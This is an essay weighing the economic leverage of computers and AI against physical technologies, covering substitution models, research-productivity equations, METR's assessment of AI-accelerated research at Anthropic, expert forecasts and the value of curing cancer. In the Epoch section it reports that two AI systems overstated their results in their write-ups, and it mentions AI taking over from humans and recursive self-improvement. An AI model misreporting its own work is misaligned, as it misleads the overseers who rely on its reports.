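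David estimated that computers were about as widespread in the American economy in the late 1980s as electric power had been in its factories around 1900. He expected a similar surge in productivity once companies had reorganised their work around computers, which many had not done. They often used personal computers to produce more elaborate documents, for example, and staff lost time learning each new version of the software. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s but slowed again in many countries from the mid-2000s.

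His comparison explains why the benefits of computers came late, but not why they were so small given the enormous fall in price. Electricity became about 20 times cheaper, yet it helped produce a larger surge in manufacturing than computers produced in the whole economy. The economist Robert Gordon also doubted, in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), that computers had done as much as the inventions of 1860 to 1900. Electricity, a physical technology, was just as slow to bring benefits, so the delay doesn't count against cognitive technologies in particular.

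### A model with a ceiling

Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, argue that the gains were small because intelligence "saturates". Each addition of intelligence helps less than the one before because people and machines still have to do the physical work. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* illustrates this with a ball player. A cleverer brain helps the player hit more balls, but some will always be too far away or too fast.

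Their model of the whole economy is

$$Y=\left[\tau P^{\rho}+(1-\tau)I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

$Y$ is total output. $P$ is physical work, which includes everything that acts directly on the world, such as hands, trucks and machine tools. $I$ is intelligence, meaning work that people or computers could do remotely. $\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on physical work. $\rho$, which must be below 1, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative, the inputs are complements in the strong sense that a fixed amount of either one limits output. If it is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes.

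Suppose both inputs have equal weight, so that $\tau=0.5$. Output then changes as follows:

| Physical work $P$ | Intelligence $I$ | Output if $\rho=-1$ (complements) | Output if $\rho=0.5$ (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.92 | 32.57 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 |

If intelligence and physical work are complements, the first tenfold increase in intelligence raises output by 82 per cent and the second by only 9 per cent. Even unlimited intelligence could not more than double output. After those two increases, doubling physical work nearly doubles output, because physical work has become the bottleneck. If the two are substitutes, more intelligence can raise output without limit, and once intelligence is abundant, doubling physical work adds less than 8 per cent.

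The last row shows that the ceiling works in both directions. An economy with a hundred times as much machinery and no more intelligence also gets stuck just below 2. The model therefore doesn't support the view that physical technologies matter more in general. The input worth adding is whichever one is scarce, and people have to look at the economy to find out which it is.

The height of each ceiling depends on the weights. When $\rho$ is negative, unlimited intelligence raises output to $\tau^{1/\rho}P$, and unlimited physical work raises it to $(1-\tau)^{1/\rho}I$. Kording and Marinescu set $\tau$ at 0.2 and $\rho$ at −0.67 in their main simulations. If both inputs start at 1, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by about 11, and unlimited physical work by only about 1.4. With these values, adding intelligence is much more valuable than adding physical work. An economy growing by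 2 per cent a year takes about 120 years to become 11 times as large, so reaching such a ceiling within a decade or two would transform society. But Kording and Marinescu chose 0.2 because it produced an interesting pattern of wages, rather than basing it on any measurement.

### The evidence for complements

Nobody has measured $\rho$ directly either, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge. They borrowed a figure for how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital. When capital becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to labour, those manufacturers use about 6 per cent less capital per worker, which makes capital and labour complements. Treating capital as physical work and labour as intelligence is a rough approximation, because many factory workers do manual work and a lot of factory equipment contains computers.

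They also cite a study of individuals, which found that cognitive ability declines slightly among the top 3 per cent of earners, and take this as a sign of diminishing returns. But the study measured the average ability of people at each level of pay, and to show diminishing returns they would need the average pay of people at each level of ability. The two can follow very different patterns. Suppose every IQ point added £1,000 to a person's pay, and a lottery gave one person in a hundred an extra £1 million a year. The top 1 per cent of earners would be the lottery winners, with an average IQ of 100, and the people with the highest IQs would come just below them. Average ability would fall at the very top of the pay scale even though each extra IQ point still added £1,000.

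Kording and Marinescu also mention the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed children with IQs above 140 into adult life. Many but not all did fairly well, and Terman had turned away two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low. This suggests that success depends on more than a test score, but intelligence could still have large returns. Nobel Prizes are so rare that even a very gifted group of children might win none. In any case, we can learn little from differences in IQ between people about a supply of intelligence that could grow a thousandfold.

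Their evidence about research is stronger. In fields from computer chips to farming and medicine, the number of researchers has risen for decades while the progress each one contributes has fallen. More computing did not reverse the trend in medicine. This is good evidence of diminishing returns to research, but a shortage of physical inputs is only one possible cause. Researchers may also have made the easiest discoveries first, in which case adding laboratories would also bring diminishing returns.

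The small contribution of computers to growth also fits the model, but spending on them is harder to reconcile with it. When an input becomes cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it if it is a complement to everything else, and a larger share if it is a substitute. The share of computers and office equipment in American capital rose 23-fold between 1945 and 2000, while the price of computing collapsed. Computers evidently replaced something, and much of it was probably the work of clerks and typists. The model counts that work as intelligence too, so the trend does not show that thinking can replace steel or fuel.

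Complementarity still seems likely in most industries. A better control system can reduce waste in a car factory, but every car still needs metal and an assembly line. The relationship can change, however. Video calls have replaced some business flights, and Kording and Marinescu accept that the ceiling would disappear if technology turned enough physical tasks into virtual ones.

### Calculation and judgement

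A defender of the leverage claim can reply that the old computers were not intelligent in the relevant sense, because they could not work out for themselves how to reach a goal. A payroll program follows steps that a programmer has written. If the data arrive in the wrong form, the program fails, and a person has to find another way. No computer in 2007 could have done the job of an ordinary office manager, even though Nordhaus wrote that year that computers were approaching the computational capacity of the human brain.

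The same kind of formula can express this reply. Suppose intelligence itself combines calculation with judgement, and that the two are complements with equal weight and $\rho=-1$. Judgement stays at 1, because only people can supply it, and calculation rises a trillionfold. Intelligence then rises to just under 2. If physical work also stays at 1, total output is

$$Y=\frac{2\times 1\times 2}{1+2}\approx 1.33.$$

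A trillionfold improvement in calculation has raised output by a third. An equally large improvement in both calculation and judgement would have doubled output. The history of computers therefore shows how little improving one mental ability may add when others are scarce, but we can't infer from it how much a machine with all of them would add.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the argument from intelligence in another way. Most cognitive technologies improve only a few abilities, and the others then become the bottleneck. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* similarly argues that AI's hardest problems will limit its effect on the economy.

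### Machines that build machines

The model's ceiling also depends on holding physical work fixed. If intelligence and physical work both double, output doubles too, however poorly one replaces the other. A sufficiently capable AI could design factories, operate robots and use them to build more robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) allows for this. In its model, every machine needs instructions from a person or an AI, and robots count as capital, so an economy can keep adding them. Physical work still complements intelligence, but it can grow without more human workers.

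How much this matters depends on how fast physical work can grow. Capital in use in the United States grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it about every 21 years. If robots could double it every two years, the ceiling would rise about ten times as fast.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains why some economists expect runaway growth once AI can do all human work. Output would then depend only on things the economy can produce more of. Let output be proportional to $K^{\alpha}$, where $K$ stands for all machines, including computers. If $\alpha$ is exactly 1, doubling the machines doubles output, and growth can continue at the same rate indefinitely. If $\alpha$ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, doubling the machines raises output by only 87 per cent, so each machine yields less output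 to reinvest and growth eventually slows. Land and easily mined ores are limited, so $\alpha$ may plausibly be below 1 in the long run, though growth could be very fast before it slowed.

Kording and Marinescu reply that if robots took over much physical work, their model could instead divide tasks into those that machines can do and those that still need people. Human work would then be the bottleneck, and the ceiling would remain. That is a large concession, because physical work as such would no longer be the scarce input. They think machines are unlikely to replace all human labour, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the rate they cite, it fell by a factor of about 33,000 over the same period.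 But people designed and built those robots, so the fall in their price is weak evidence of how quickly AI systems could engineer better ones.

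## Artificial intelligence since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI systems have since taken over some of the judgement that older computers left to people. Developers train these systems to predict human writing, then reward them for good answers and finished tasks. The best ones can plan a piece of work, write and run programs, and try another approach when a step fails. If computers added little to growth because judgement was still scarce, AI should add more. AI systems can also do some of the research that produces better AI, so the feedback claim is no longer only a prediction.

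### Two promises from 2007

Yudkowsky's 2007 list of feats included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cure for obesity. AI has since produced the proof. Doctors now have effective drugs for obesity, but those did not come from AI.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, solved a problem that mathematicians had been trying to solve for 167 years. Alpöge guided the approach but has said that Claude was far ahead near the end. He released the proof on 20 November 2026. It is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

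The proof is strong evidence for the leverage claim in a field where thought is the scarce input. The number of mathematicians grew enormously after 1859, but none of them proved the hypothesis, so adding more people of the usual kind had not been enough. The work needed no patients, ore or factories, and a computer could check each step immediately. But the proof has done little for human welfare so far. Mathematicians had long been proving theorems that assumed the hypothesis was true, so many of its uses did not have to wait for a proof.

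The obesity drugs came from ordinary pharmacology. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. In the main trial, 1,961 adults injected either the drug or a placebo every week. After 68 weeks, those on the drug had lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their weight, compared with 2.4 per cent for those on the placebo. Tirzepatide, a newer drug, produced a loss of about 21 per cent at its highest dose. People tend to regain much of the weight when they stop taking either drug.

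Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that researchers identified in the 1980s. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes, and chemists spent years finding versions that last for a week. Jeffrey Flier, who worked on an early GLP-1 project, recalls that Pfizer dropped it around 1990 because the company doubted that people with diabetes would accept an injected drug besides insulin. Better judgement might have saved years then, but it could not have shortened a 68-week trial.

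### Effects on productivity so far

Surveys of workers and companies suggest that AI's contribution to the whole economy was still modest in 2025. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates that AI was saving 1.6 per cent of all American working hours by August 2025, and that it could have raised output per hour by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT's release. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, or about two-thirds of what Crafts reports for computers and communications equipment before 1990. The output estimate relies on workers' reports of the time they saved and assumes they used this time to produce more.

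*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent said it had affected neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

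According to official figures, American output per hour in business grew by more than 2 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. But AI is only one of several possible causes, and productivity growth often rises for a few years and then falls back.

All these figures predate the much stronger systems of late 2026. Even so, AI's test scores have risen faster than its effects on the economy. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest several reasons for the gap. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their systems for the tests. Designers also often choose a difficulty that distinguishes new AI systems from older ones, without checking how well a person would do.

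Hong and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI gave AI systems some of their own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best systems scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round, in which none of six systems met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may be worth much less than two-thirds of a finished one, because somebody has to find out which requirements it misses.

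### The research equation

The feedback claim concerns research rather than office work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) offers a simple equation that makes the claim precise:

$$\text{growth rate of }A=\alpha\,S\,A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is zero, the same research effort produces the same percentage growth for ever. If $\beta$ is 1, effort has to double each time technology doubles to keep growth steady.

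Bloom and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from how quickly growth per unit of research effort had fallen. The number of transistors on a computer chip rose by about 35 per cent a year for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Growth per unit of effort fell by 6.8 per cent a year, and dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a $\beta$ of about 0.2. In the whole American economy, growth per unit of effort fell by 5.1 per cent a year while technology improved by about 1.65 per cent a year, which gives a $\beta$ of 3.1.

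If AI does the research, so that $S$ rises in proportion to $A$, then $S = cA$ for some constant $c$, and the right-hand side becomes $\alpha c A^{1-\beta}$. Growth accelerates if $\beta$ is below 1, holds steady if it equals 1, and slows if it is above 1. Each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by about 1.7 with the value of $\beta$ for chips, but cuts it by more than three-quarters with the value for the whole economy.

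Neither value clearly applies to AI, partly because $\beta$ depends on the units of measurement. If Bloom and colleagues had measured chips by the square root of the number of transistors, the growth rate would have been half as high and $\beta$ twice as large for the same chips. AI capability has no natural unit, so nobody can simply look up its $\beta$. It is also an assumption that research effort rises "in step" with capability, since a small improvement in an AI system might make it a much better researcher or hardly help.

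Another difficulty is that research takes more than thought. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so $S$ includes laboratories and equipment as well as people. An AI system that thinks faster does not automatically get more computers for its experiments. To allow for this, suppose that a 1 per cent rise in capability increases the supply of research labour by $\sigma$ per cent, and that 1 per cent more labour increases total research effort by $\lambda$ per cent. Growth then accelerates only if

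$$k=\frac{\sigma\lambda}{\beta}>1.$$

This $k$ means the same as the $k$ in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. If labour rises in step with capability and contributes half of research effort, so that $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, then $k$ is 2.5 using $\beta$ for chips and 0.16 using $\beta$ for the whole economy.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on tests, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives their main conclusion, that Anthropic's systems were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be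 surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The public estimate uses an index that combines scores from many tests. METR found that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included systems from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier systems, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that other developers may have tuned their systems more closely to the tests.

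METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the amount of computing used to train the systems. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's AI for free. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These arrangements are reasonable, but they leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

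Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress, defined as twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Either observed or expected acceleration counts. In early November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future systems, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the systems of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

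### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work of researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI systems improve partly because developers use more computing and partly because they find better methods. Suppose better methods normally supply a share $s$ of the progress. If the computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve $x$ times as fast to double the total, where

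$$sx+(1-s)=2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=1+\frac{1}{s}.$$

*My picture of the present in AI* puts $s$ at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent, which makes $x$ between 2.25 and 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two contribute equally, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and making methods improve $x$ times as fast requires $x^2$ times as much labour, or between 4 and 9 times. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now get about ten times as much done as they would without AI.

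Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but that does not make people better at judging their own speed.

If Cotra is roughly right, AI research shows both the power and the limits of extra thinking. Ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, because experiments still need computers. But Cotra points out that Anthropic could probably not have doubled its pace by hiring any number of people, so in terms of results, AI was worth more to the company than any realistic amount of human labour.

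A doubling also differs from sustained acceleration. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would jump, but it would slow towards its old rate as ideas got harder to find. For progress to keep speeding up, each improvement in AI has to raise research effort by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty. METR's result shows that $k$ is above 0, which few people doubted, but not that it is above 1.

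In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he was surprised by how much research labour a moderate improvement in AI had produced, which suggests that $\sigma$ is high. He changed his view of $\lambda$ less. Because progress doubled without faster growth in computing, he rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour would have achieved little, but he thinks a shortage of computing could still slow progress later. He also thinks research effort turns into better AI slightly more easily than he had assumed. Davidson concludes that the loop could "still go either way" once AI does all the research.

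Some commentators are much more confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's loop.) But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most useful for estimating $\lambda$. Better tests may not settle the matter soon either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

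### What AI systems cannot yet do alone

OpenAI's figures suggest that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a program editor, help more with some research tasks than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished systems. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

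Doubling an agent's success rate on single tasks can raise its success rate on whole projects by much more. If a project requires five such tasks in a row to succeed, an agent with a 23 per cent chance at each would finish about one project in 1,600. At 46 per cent it would finish about one in 49, which is 32 times as many but still very few. In practice people check the work and agents can try again, so the true rates are surely higher. Still, the calculation shows how AI can improve very quickly and remain unable to run a long project alone.

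Inventing a new method seems to be harder for AI than carrying out a task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked AI systems to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which lets a system learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the published method, and they could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer systems, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully match it.

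The test covers a single invention, and it set a high standard because Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded, while most researchers' ideas fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched the paper either. Still, 15 per cent is far below what it would take to replace the researchers who wrote it.

Epoch's result is compatible with METR's. A researcher with a good idea may once have needed a month to write the code, run the experiments and find the errors, and AI can now do much of that in days. The researcher can test many more ideas but still has to think of the best ones. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. If AI speeds up the work but people still have to choose what to try, human judgement is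 the current bottleneck in AI research, as it was when computers made calculation easy. The loop would become much stronger if AI could supply that judgement too, but we cannot predict when that will happen from tests of single tasks.

### A century in a decade, or the pace of institutions

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought think that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, even without a sudden leap in ability. They argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the number of AI researchers that developers could run has been on course to grow about 25-fold. This is because the computing available for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of AI of a given ability that each unit of computing can run grows about tenfold. If AI research effort equalled human effort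 one year and the trend continued, the combined total would be about 13 times as large a year later.

With a $\beta$ of 3.1 in the research equation, research effort has to grow about a hundredfold to keep technology improving at 1.5 per cent a year for a century. Making the same progress in ten years takes ten times as much effort at every stage, so effort has to reach about a thousand times today's level. If AI research effort started equal to people's and grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that level in a little over two years. AI could therefore produce a century of progress in a decade even with the higher value of $\beta$, if research consisted only of thinking. If experiments make up half of research effort and do not increase, AI effort has to grow a millionfold, which takes a little over four years at the same rate. If physical work limits output as strictly as in Kording and Marinescu's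 model, no increase in AI effort is enough.

These calculations also depend on the trend continuing, and the number of chips cannot grow 2.5-fold a year without more factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slowest where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. The Riemann proof and the history of the obesity drugs fit that expectation.

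Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They differ in thinking that the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and more open-ended tasks.

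Most of the economic evidence so far supports Kapoor and colleagues. AI systems can prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, yet four out of five firms saw no effect on their productivity. But this evidence comes from AI's early years and would look much the same if AI were about to transform the economy. Factories gained little from electricity in its first 30 years. And METR's findings come from a company that is unusually free of the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe, since its staff are eager to use AI and can change how they work almost immediately.

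Both sides agree that human institutions are slow. Kapoor and colleagues think this slowness holds back the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse see it mainly as a danger, because new technology could arrive faster than people can decide what to do about it. They ask the reader to imagine the past century's technology arriving on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Each side is probably right about different technologies. Regulators must approve a new drug before hospitals can use it, but a criminal can use a new way of breaking into computers without anyone's approval.

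### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, an American statistician and writer, has proposed ranking technologies on a ten-level scale named after the Richter scale for earthquakes. Mowshowitz quotes his definitions of the levels in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 5 is a product that matters in its own category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers. Post-it notes just reach level 6, and the video recorder is near the top of that level. Credit cards and social media are at level 7, among the leading inventions of a decade. Silver intends the scale to be logarithmic, so that technologies at each level are ten times as powerful as those one level below and about a tenth as common.

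The Forecasting Research Institute used the scale to ask how important AI will be by 2040. It put the question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes scientists, economists and industry leaders, and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers from a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026:

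| Level | Silver's examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Credit cards, social media | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, printing, nuclear weapons | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | AI taking over from humans as the dominant power | 11% | 8.5% |

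Experts gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

An average level can mislead on a logarithmic scale. If level 8 counts as 1 unit of impact, level 9 counts as 10 and level 10 as 100. Given the experts' probabilities, the three levels contribute 0.35, 2.4 and 11 units to the expected impact. Level 10 accounts for about 80 per cent of the total, though the experts gave it only an 11 per cent chance. Someone who cares about the expected impact would learn more from the experts' reasons for choosing 11 per cent than from the average level of about 8.

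The survey is a useful record of what informed people expected and how their views changed, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen. The same panel's median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported a system that could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts also answered before the Riemann proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

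Silver's scale cannot settle whether cognitive technologies matter more, because it has no defined unit. He puts printing at the same level as agriculture, although the more cautious estimates suggest that early presses made cities about 20 per cent larger, while farming made cities possible. Ranking technologies by lives saved or by growth would produce a different list. The scale also ignores whether someone else would soon have made the same invention, so one that several rivals were about to make scores as highly as one that nobody else had thought of. Most of Silver's examples at levels 8 and 9 are physical technologies, but this reflects which inventions he finds impressive more than it reflects the value of improving thought.

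A high rank also does not mean that a technology is beneficial. Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, and his main example of level 10 is AI taking control from people. He thinks AI at that level would be either extremely good or extremely bad, with roughly even odds, while Mowshowitz thinks the odds are worse. When the panel answered a separate question about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5 per cent of experts, 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 42 per cent of the public expected it to be positive.

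## A cure for cancer

Silver's scale has no defined unit, but economists have estimated the value of ending cancer in years of life and in money. A cure is also on Yudkowsky's 2007 list of feats. If the leverage claim is right, AI should be worth more than the cure, because it could help find this cure and many others. That depends on how much a cure is worth and whether a lack of thinking is delaying it.

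### Three more years of life

Cancer kills more people than anything except cardiovascular disease, according to IARC (2026), the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. Sung, Filho and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Global cancer statistics 2024* that there were 20.6 million new cases and 9.8 million deaths in 2024. They expect about 34 million new cases a year by 2050, simply because the population will grow and age.

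Yet ending cancer would add only a few years to the average life. In *The price of curing cancer*, Gandjour (2021) removed cancer deaths from Germany's records of deaths at each age and recalculated life expectancy. A newborn would gain 3.25 years. Similar studies found gains of 3.6 years for girls and 4.1 for boys in the Netherlands, and 2 to 3 years in the United States.

The gain is small because most people die of something else, and most of those who die of cancer are old enough that another disease would kill them before long. About a quarter of Germans die of cancer. If saving them raises average life expectancy by 3.25 years, each of them gains about 13. At that rate, preventing 9.8 million cancer deaths a year would add roughly 127 million years of life each year. The worldwide figure is rough, since cancer patients in poorer countries tend to be younger but also face more dangers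 besides cancer.

### Fifty trillion dollars

In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) put a price on these years using the extra pay people accept for taking risks. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident that year. Ten thousand workers would together receive an extra $5 million, and on average one more would die, so economists say the workers value a "statistical life" at $5 million. Murphy and Topel used $6.3 million, divided it among the remaining years of a person's life, and added the benefits to future generations. They concluded that a 1 per cent fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to Americans, and a cure about $50 trillion.

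That is a single sum covering all future years. At the 3.5 per cent interest rate they used for future births, it equals $1.75 trillion a year, or about 14 per cent of American output in 2004. By comparison, the growth that Crafts attributes to computers and communications equipment between 1974 and 1990 made American output about 11 per cent larger. On this measure, the value of a cure for cancer is in the same range as that of the early decades of computing, though the value of longer life is not income that people can spend.

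The $50 trillion figure leaves out benefits to people in other countries, the relief of not being ill, and the cost of treatment, which could be enormous. Germany pays about €101,000 for each year of life that new cancer drugs add, and Gandjour calculates that ending cancer at that price would triple the country's health spending. Murphy and Topel value a year of life at $373,000 for a 50-year-old man and at less than half that by age 80. Even an expensive cure might therefore be worth buying, but people would have to give up a lot of other things to pay for it.

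Progress against one disease also makes progress against others more valuable, because someone who survives a heart attack may live long enough to need a cancer drug. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further medical progress by 18 per cent.

Slowing ageing would delay many diseases at once. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, estimate that slowing it enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. These estimates assume that a statistical life is worth $11.5 million. On that assumption, Murphy and Topel's $50 trillion for a cancer cure becomes about $91 trillion, for a gain of two or three years. Slowing ageing enough to add three years would be worth $112 trillion. The two studies differ in other ways too, but their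 values per added year are fairly close. The main advantage of slowing ageing is that it could add more than three years.

These estimates are uncertain, though less so than they may appear. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* describes a 270-fold difference between the $38 trillion and an earlier estimate of $7.1 trillion, but it seems to treat the $38 trillion as a yearly sum and to spread the $7.1 trillion over 50 years. When Scott and colleagues matched the earlier study's main assumptions, they got $21 trillion, about three times the earlier estimate.

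### One name for many diseases

A cure for cancer would be a large collection of cures. Sung and colleagues list 34 types of cancer. Lung cancer causes the most deaths, but a perfect cure for it would prevent fewer than a fifth of cancer deaths. Curing the five types that cause the most deaths (lung, bowel, liver, breast and stomach) would prevent about half.

Even a single tumour can need several drugs, because its cells mutate as they divide. Suppose a tumour contains a billion cells and one in ten million resists a drug. About a hundred cells will survive and can grow into a new tumour. If a second drug works in a different way and resistance to it is just as rare, only one cell in a hundred trillion will resist both. Doctors combine drugs for this reason, but researchers have to find suitable drugs for each type of cancer. Gandjour regards a single miracle drug as unrealistic and notes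 that the new cancer drugs in one German analysis typically extended life by 4.7 months.

Preventing many cancer deaths requires no new discoveries in biology. According to Sung and colleagues, people could avoid 48 per cent of cancer deaths, or about 4.7 million a year, by known means. Prevention, such as giving up smoking and avoiding infections that cause cancer, accounts for 33 percentage points, and earlier diagnosis and better access to treatment account for the other 15. In sub-Saharan Africa, the avoidable share is above 60 per cent. A very capable AI might find cheaper ways to run clinics or better ways to help people stop smoking, but the main shortages are of money, staff and willingness to change. New ideas matter more for the remaining half of cancer deaths.

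### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, thinks that even there, progress is limited by experiments. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a machine cleverer than any human appears in 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every scientific paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a researcher's intelligence does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers still have to check them against real cells and patients. Kelly accepts that AI would accelerate science, but objects to the idea that discoveries would come almost at once.

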